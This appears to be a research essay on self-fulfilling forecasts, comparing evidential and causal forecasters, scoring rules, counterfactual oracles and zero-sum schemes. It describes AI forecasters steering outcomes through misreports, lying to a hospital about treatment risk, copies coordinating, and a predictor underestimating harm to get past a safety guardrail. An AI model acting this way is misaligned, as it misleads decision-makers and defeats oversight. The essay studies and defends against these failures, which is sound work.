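Training creates a further gap between a chat model's advice and its forecasts. People or other models may have rewarded its answers about decision theory for sounding well argued and its forecasts for being accurate, so it might not apply the same procedure to both. The prisoner's dilemma experiments are more relevant because the models have to choose, but they choose a move in a game that rewards good choices. A request for a probability doesn't by itself give a model a reason to prefer one outcome.

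### Forecasts that people follow or ignore

Hubinger and colleagues propose a test of a model's forecasts. The researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it says, then ask it to predict something complex that they will do, such as which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then repeat the question but tell the model that they will ignore its answer. If it predicts simpler experiments when it expects them to follow its answer, it may be choosing predictions that are easy to fulfil.

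A helpful chat model might have another reason to change its answer. If people will do whatever it says, its prediction is also an instruction, and it may suggest a simple experiment because that seems like good advice. Asking for a numerical forecast where the model has no obvious reason to favor any outcome would avoid much of this problem.

The concert example would work as a test. In one version, the researchers tell the model that they will seal its forecast until after the concert. In the other, they tell it that they will publish the forecast before tickets go on sale. They describe how buyers respond to a published figure and ask only for the probability of a sell-out. Asking for a high score would test whether the model can find the best-scoring report, not whether it looks for it unasked.

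| Kind of forecaster | Sealed forecast | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that nobody publishes a forecast | 50% | 50% |
| Finds the fixed point | 50% | 60% |
| Maximises the expected quadratic score | 50% | 80% |

An honest forecaster should move to 60%, so a change in the report doesn't prove steering. A report well beyond the fixed point is the sign of steering. The researchers should also ask the model, in separate sessions, how likely a sell-out would be after various published figures. If the model overestimates its influence on buyers, even an honest report could be well above 60%.

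Some models might just be optimistic about concerts. The researchers could check this with a second concert for which f(x) = 0.24 + 0.4x. Its fixed point is 40%, and its best-scoring report is 20%. A model that is merely optimistic will report too high a figure for both concerts, while a score-seeking model will report too high a figure for the first and too low a figure for the second. The researchers could also vary the scoring rule and tell the model which one they will use. For the first concert, a score-seeking model should move from 80% to about 73% when the rule changes from quadratic to logarithmic, but a model that finds fixed points should stay at 60%.

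Both EDT and CDT recommend steering in the published version. To separate them, the researchers would need a third version, in which the promoter has already advertised a correct prediction of the model's report and ticket sales are over.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that tests of behaviour can't rule out deception, because a model could hide its aims by giving the expected answers. They also intend the questions for models that haven't trained on them. A developer could train a model to report 60% in the concert example, but the model might still steer in other forecasts.

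A model might also steer because it is imitating a person who would. Hubinger and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with people's. If people given the concert questions also reported 80%, a model that did so might only be predicting how a person would answer. Its published forecast would affect ticket sales in the same way, but a different prompt might be enough to change its answer.

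## What an evidential forecaster would do, and which safeguards would hold

If tests like these showed that a forecaster picks its reports for their expected score, its readers would want to know how misleading the reports could be. Oesterheld and colleagues answer this for any forecaster that maximises S(p, f(p)). That includes a causal forecaster whose report changes the event, so most of their results are not specific to EDT.

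### How large the errors can be

No strictly proper scoring rule prevents misreporting in general. The proof starts with a case where the event's probability after a forecast of p, written f(p), always equals p. Any forecast short of certainty then has a lower expected score than some other forecast. The problem remains if the probability shifts slightly towards 60%, so that f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06. The only accurate report is then 60%, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. A report of 100% is slightly inaccurate, because it makes the event 96% likely, but its expected score is 0.92.

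Such cases are typical, since a best-scoring report between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. For a single event, the size of its error is

|p − f(p)| = |f′(p)| × |g(p)| / g′(p)

Here f′(p) is the forecaster's influence, g(p) is the reward for a more predictable event, and g′(p) measures how heavily the rule penalizes inaccuracy. In the concert example, the formula gives an error of 12 points for the 80% report. The report is further than that from the fixed point, because the event's probability has moved part of the way with it. Dividing the error by 1 minus the slope of f gives the distance to the fixed point, 20 points.

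With a slope of 0.4, the error can reach 20 points under the quadratic scoring rule but only about 9 under the logarithmic rule.

When there are only two outcomes, a suitable rule can make the error as small as you like if you know an upper bound on the slope of f. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which g grows exponentially. If g(p) = e^(kp), the error is the slope divided by k. With k = 40, the concert forecaster reports 61.7% and the chance of a sell-out is 60.7%.

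But this rule barely penalizes errors at low probabilities. The expected penalty for overstating the chance by five percentage points is about 79 trillion times as large when the true chance is 90% as when it is 10%. A system trained on such scores might learn almost nothing about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

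With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given limit on its slope. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Reports that would score equally well if accurate form curves in this triangle, like contour lines on a map. If moving the report sideways along a contour shifts the real probabilities towards a higher contour, where the outcome is more predictable, the forecaster gains by misreporting in that direction. With two outcomes, the possible reports form a line, which has no sideways direction.

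The theorem is compatible with useful accuracy. When influence is weak, the unavoidable error in the proof is only about 1.3% of the limit on the slope. To see what errors might be typical, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions with five outcomes and scored the forecaster with the quadratic rule. They abandoned 52 runs that took more than two minutes, leaving 948.

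| Distance of the best-scoring report from | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The actual probabilities | 0.100 | 0.076 |
| The fixed point | 0.152 | 0.092 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. An error of 0.1 could mean overstating one outcome by nine percentage points and understating each of the other four by just over two. The size of the error correlated at 0.31 with the strength of the forecaster's influence and at 0.41 with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal chances, so misreporting tended to be worse where the outcome was already more predictable. These averages probably overstate the problem for ordinary forecasts, because a confident report in the simulation could completely change the mixture of outcomes.

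### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

Even a forecaster restricted to accurate reports (fixed points) may prefer one to another. The expected score of an accurate report is a convex function of the probabilities, so if one fixed point is a weighted average of others, at least one of the others scores higher. With two outcomes, the best fixed point is therefore always the one that gives the first outcome its highest or lowest probability.

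In the bank example, the outer two fixed points tie under the quadratic score, but the tie disappears once the forecaster may misreport:

| Report of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (the best low report) | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster would announce about 97%, and the chance of a run would be about 94%. Readers cause the run by reacting to the forecast, so a causal forecaster that accounts for its influence on them would announce the same figure.

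The exponential rule would make matters worse for the bank, because its reward for an accurate report always rises with the probability of the event. With k = 40, the forecaster reports a run at about 93%, the actual chance is about 92%, and the bank probably fails. If the newspaper instead asked for the probability that the bank survives, the same rule would favour the fixed point where a run has a 10% chance. Someone would therefore have to know which outcome is better before writing each question.

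### Coordinating with copies

Behaviour unique to an evidential forecaster appears when its report has no effect on the event it predicts. Suppose a band plays in two towns on the same night, and two copies of one forecaster each predict whether one of the concerts will sell out. Fans in each town hear only the forecast for the other town, which they take as a sign of the band's popularity. If one copy reports y, the chance of a sell-out in the other town is 0.36 + 0.4y. The table gives one copy's expected quadratic score.

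| | The other copy reports 60% | The other copy reports 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Report 60% | 0.520 | 0.552 |
| Report 80% | 0.440 | 0.536 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other copy does, 60% scores higher than 80%, so a causal forecaster has no reason to exaggerate. But if both copies always give the same report, they score 0.536 each by saying 80% and only 0.520 each by saying 60%. An evidential forecaster says 80%, although it can't affect its own concert and has never communicated with its copy. If these were the only two reports available, it would need to be at least 87.5% confident that the other copy would match it to choose 80%.

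Coordination can also restore influence that people have deliberately divided. In the prediction market described earlier, ten causal traders with equal influence each report about 60.7%. If the traders are instead evidential and copies of one another, each treats its own report as evidence about what all ten will report, and they all report 80%.

### Would it make the world more predictable?

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an extreme version of the worry: "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". A forecaster with a strong enough preference for predictable outcomes might favour a catastrophe. Hudson mentions several ways such a preference could arise without being directly trained. A model might learn to search through possible predictions, companies might keep the models with the best records, or a model trained on historical data might generalise badly when its forecasts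 start to affect outcomes.

Even then, the forecaster needs a powerful way to affect events. The chance of a run stays between about 8% and 95% whatever figure the newspaper prints, because the forecast can influence readers only through that number. A system that writes long texts has many more ways to influence people. Copies could also combine many small influences by coordinating, but only if they respond to similar incentives and regard their choices as linked.

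The catastrophic case also requires the forecaster to gain from predictability beyond the question it is answering. A forecaster scored on one concert has no reason to make the whole world orderly. Hubinger and colleagues assume for much of their analysis that a predictor makes each output the best prediction possible and doesn't use early outputs to make later predictions easier. Such a predictor wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. The catastrophic case therefore needs much stronger assumptions than the bank or concert cases, which only require the forecaster to compare scores on one question.

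### Scoring only unread reports

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which receives a score only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose software sometimes deletes the concert forecast at random, before anyone reads it, and scores the forecaster only on those occasions. If concerts sell out half the time without a forecast, the best report is 50%. The forecaster can't raise its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the forecasts that are scored.

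This cuts every causal route from the report to its score, but other systems' reports may still reach people. Suppose a rival newspaper uses a copy of the forecaster. Buyers normally give the two figures equal weight. When they see only the rival's figure, they respond to it as strongly as they would to both. The consequence-blind forecaster in the table expects any published figure to be 50% on average.

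| Forecaster | Both figures published | Own figure deleted when scored | Both figures deleted when scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Causal | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| Consequence-blind | 56% | 56% | 50% |

Deleting one figure stops the causal forecaster from exaggerating but leaves the evidential one at 80%, because its report is still evidence of what the rival printed. Deleting both solves the problem for all three. In practice, the developer would have to delete the reports of every sufficiently similar system at once, including other companies' systems. Even then, a promoter could advertise a prediction of the deleted report.

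Even when everything works, the 50% forecast is accurate only if readers don't see it. On the days when the newspaper prints it, the chance of a sell-out becomes 56%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the forecast already knows that the assumption behind it, that it would go unread, is false. This matters little if readers can correct for their own reaction, but to do that they need to know the response function themselves.

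### Asking about the past, or about a world without predictors

When a forecaster is asked about the past, its forecast can't affect what happened. But its forecast can still be correlated with what happened if copies of the forecaster were active at the time, as the example of the newspaper's copied forecast showed.

A question about a bank in 1931 avoids this, because no similar system existed then and nobody was anticipating the forecaster's answer. The safeguard then works against both kinds of forecaster, but it is of little use to someone deciding whether to withdraw money today. It also requires the forecaster to accept the date, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a language model has to infer when its text was collected.

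Another idea is to ask the forecaster what would happen in a world where nobody had built such predictors. If it accepted that premise, it would have no copies to coordinate with. But according to Hubinger and colleagues, users can condition a predictive model only on observations, not on the facts behind them. In their example, a model that learns that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area may conclude that he wanted to live near his family. If it also knows that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may instead infer that there was an earthquake.

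A news article announcing the end of AI research could go wrong in the same way. The model might infer that the article was false, or that an AI system wrote it, and the correlation would then remain. A forecast about an imaginary world also has no outcome to score, so the scoring rule gives the forecaster no reason to be honest.

### Forecasts conditional on what people do

A forecast can instead state the chance of an event for each way people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. If officials introduce social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents them, no single forecast can be accurate. But the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is accurate whatever the officials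 do.

Distancing separates the forecast from the outcome here, because once you know whether distancing happened, knowing the forecast gives you no more information about the number of cases. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if you know only which variables can affect which others, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when its conditions separate the forecast from the outcome in this way.

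In their main analysis, they treat the forecast as set from outside and assume that it shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Copies of the forecaster violate that assumption, because the same program produces both the forecast and the figure that influenced the event. The questioner can fix this by including the copy's figure among the conditions. The forecaster's own report is then no further evidence about the outcome, as in the tickle defence, so the causal and evidential probabilities agree. But the questioner has to identify every figure through which the report and the outcome could be correlated.

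Conditional forecasts also give a forecaster a new way to manipulate people. In an example from Hudson, a type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the hospital provides the care and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.68. If it falsely reports that care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds care, so the false forecast is never tested. The forecaster is then scored only on the accurate 90% forecast, and its expected score rises to 0.82.

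Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of manipulation in general, even when the conditions separate the forecast from the outcome. One of their solutions is to reward the forecaster for how well the resulting decision turns out. If the hospital awards one point for each survivor, honest forecasts earn 0.8 points on average and the lie earns 0.1. The hospital can then add an accuracy bonus of less than 0.7 points without making the lie attractive. Evidential copies would share an interest in keeping patients alive. Hudson objects that people often can't specify everything they value, and that a forecaster rewarded for an incomplete list has a reason to neglect the rest.

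### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's own solution, which needs no such list, uses two forecasters that give conditional forecasts. Each receives its own score minus the other's. For each treatment, the hospital takes the more favourable of the two forecasts, and it then chooses the treatment with the better one. If the forecasters manipulate the hospital into a case that is easier to predict, both scores rise equally, so the difference stays the same.

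| | The rival is honest | The rival lies about care |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 0 | +1.125 |
| Lie about care | −1.125 | 0 |

If at least one forecaster is honest, the hospital provides the care and the liar loses 2 × (0.95 − 0.20)², or 1.125 points. A causal forecaster therefore does better by being honest whatever its rival does. Hudson proves that, when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision-maker chooses its preferred option in every equilibrium, and the forecasts for that option are honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

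The proof treats the rival's report as constant. But if the two forecasters are evidential copies, each expects the other to do what it does, so only the diagonal cells are possible, and both contain zero. The forecasters therefore have no incentive either to manipulate the hospital or to be honest, although 90% of the patients die in one case and 20% in the other. If the forecasters match only 99% of the time, honesty has an advantage of 0.0225 points, which a very small reward for something else could outweigh.

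Copies at many hospitals can't raise their total score, because every pair's scores add up to zero. So the rule removes their shared reward for steering even when they remain correlated. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also considers groups of forecasters that change their reports together. Under a rule that averages their forecasts, all but one of them can together expose a liar and win points from it. Copies that always agree can't do this, because none of them can expose a lie that the others are telling.

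The design depends on the conditional format. Suppose two forecasters publish ordinary forecasts, and each extra percentage point in one forecaster's report raises the event's chance by 0.6 points. If both say 60%, the chance is 60%. If one raises its report to 70%, the chance rises to 66%, which is closer to 70% than to its rival's 60%, so the forecaster that moved gains 0.004 in score. A causal forecaster would therefore raise its report. If the forecasts are instead conditional on an action that fully separates them from the outcome, neither forecaster can change the probability this way.

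Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. The decision-maker had random preferences and was more likely to choose actions with better predicted results. Hudson deliberately trained some models with gradients that included the effect of their forecasts on this choice.

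Without the zero-sum rule, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under the zero-sum rule, accuracy and results both kept improving, and the differences were statistically significant. In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, and did so faster when the two forecasters were slightly different versions of one model than when they were identical.

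The success with identical forecasters is compatible with the worry about copies. Hudson's updates use a stop-gradient to treat the rival's forecast as fixed, so the training never counts the correlation between the two forecasts. The experiment therefore supports zero-sum scores as a training method, but doesn't test a finished system that reasons evidentially about its rival.

### Rewarding accuracy without predictability

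Boeken and colleagues propose dropping the part of the score that rewards predictability and keeping only the penalty for inaccuracy. This is difficult because the person paying the forecaster doesn't know the event's true probability, and a single outcome doesn't reveal it.

Two or more outcomes under the same forecast are enough for an unbiased estimate. If the event happens in a proportion r of n cases after a report of x, the estimated penalty is

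(r − x)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1)

Suppose the forecaster reports 80% for two similar concerts, and each then has a 68% chance of selling out.

| Concerts sold out | Probability | Estimated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 46.2% | 0.04 |
| One | 43.5% | −0.16 |
| None | 10.2% | 0.64 |

The average penalty is 0.0144, the square of the 12-point error. For a report of 60%, the average penalty is zero. An evidential forecaster now prefers 60% too, whether its report causes the sales or is only correlated with them, because a more predictable concert no longer improves its score.

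This also removes most of the reason to coordinate. An honest forecaster that knows the probabilities already has the lowest possible average penalty, so its copies can't help it do better. In the eleven-question problem, an accurate report of 50% for a coin toss would have an average penalty of zero, so the evidential forecaster would have no reason to lie about the first question.

A forecaster that doesn't know the response function still has some incentive to steer. Suppose it thinks a report of 60% is equally likely to make the event's probability 50% or 70%. It expects a penalty of 0.01, and may prefer a report whose consequences it understands better. The method also needs repeated outcomes with the same probability. A newspaper can't collect two independent results for the same bank on the same day, and an election happens only once.

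### Leaving the forecaster less to choose

Rewarding accuracy alone still doesn't determine which of several accurate forecasts the newspaper should print. Heitzig proposes that the forecaster report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on it or on any part of it. If several sets qualify, the rule selects the smallest.

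If the forecaster must answer with an interval and readers respond in a suitably regular way, the interval runs from the event's chance without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated corrections starting from that chance would reach. For the concert, the interval is 50% to 60%. For the bank, it is 10% to 50% if the chance without a forecast is 50%, but 70% to 90% if that chance is 70%. A variant that includes every fixed point would have to cover at least 10% to 90%, so savers would learn very little from it.

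Heitzig notes that the construction works whether the forecaster treats its report as an intervention or as evidence. An honest evidential forecaster could therefore use the construction with the evidential response function. But the rule only specifies what to report, and someone still has to make the forecaster follow it. Proper scoring rules are hard to design for sets of probabilities, so a score-seeking forecaster might have a reason to report a different set.

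The consequence-invariant training described earlier is meant to avoid producing a score-seeking forecaster. Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail that uses the same predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause harm, and withholds the answer if the estimated increase in risk is too high. To get past it, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that few of the predictors that training could produce would do this, and they prove a limit on the risk under that assumption.

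An evidential score-seeker would be an exception, because it could treat each underestimate as evidence that it would make the others, and so keep its errors consistent without communication between runs. The guardrail would offer little protection against it, because the same predictor would supply the estimates of harm.
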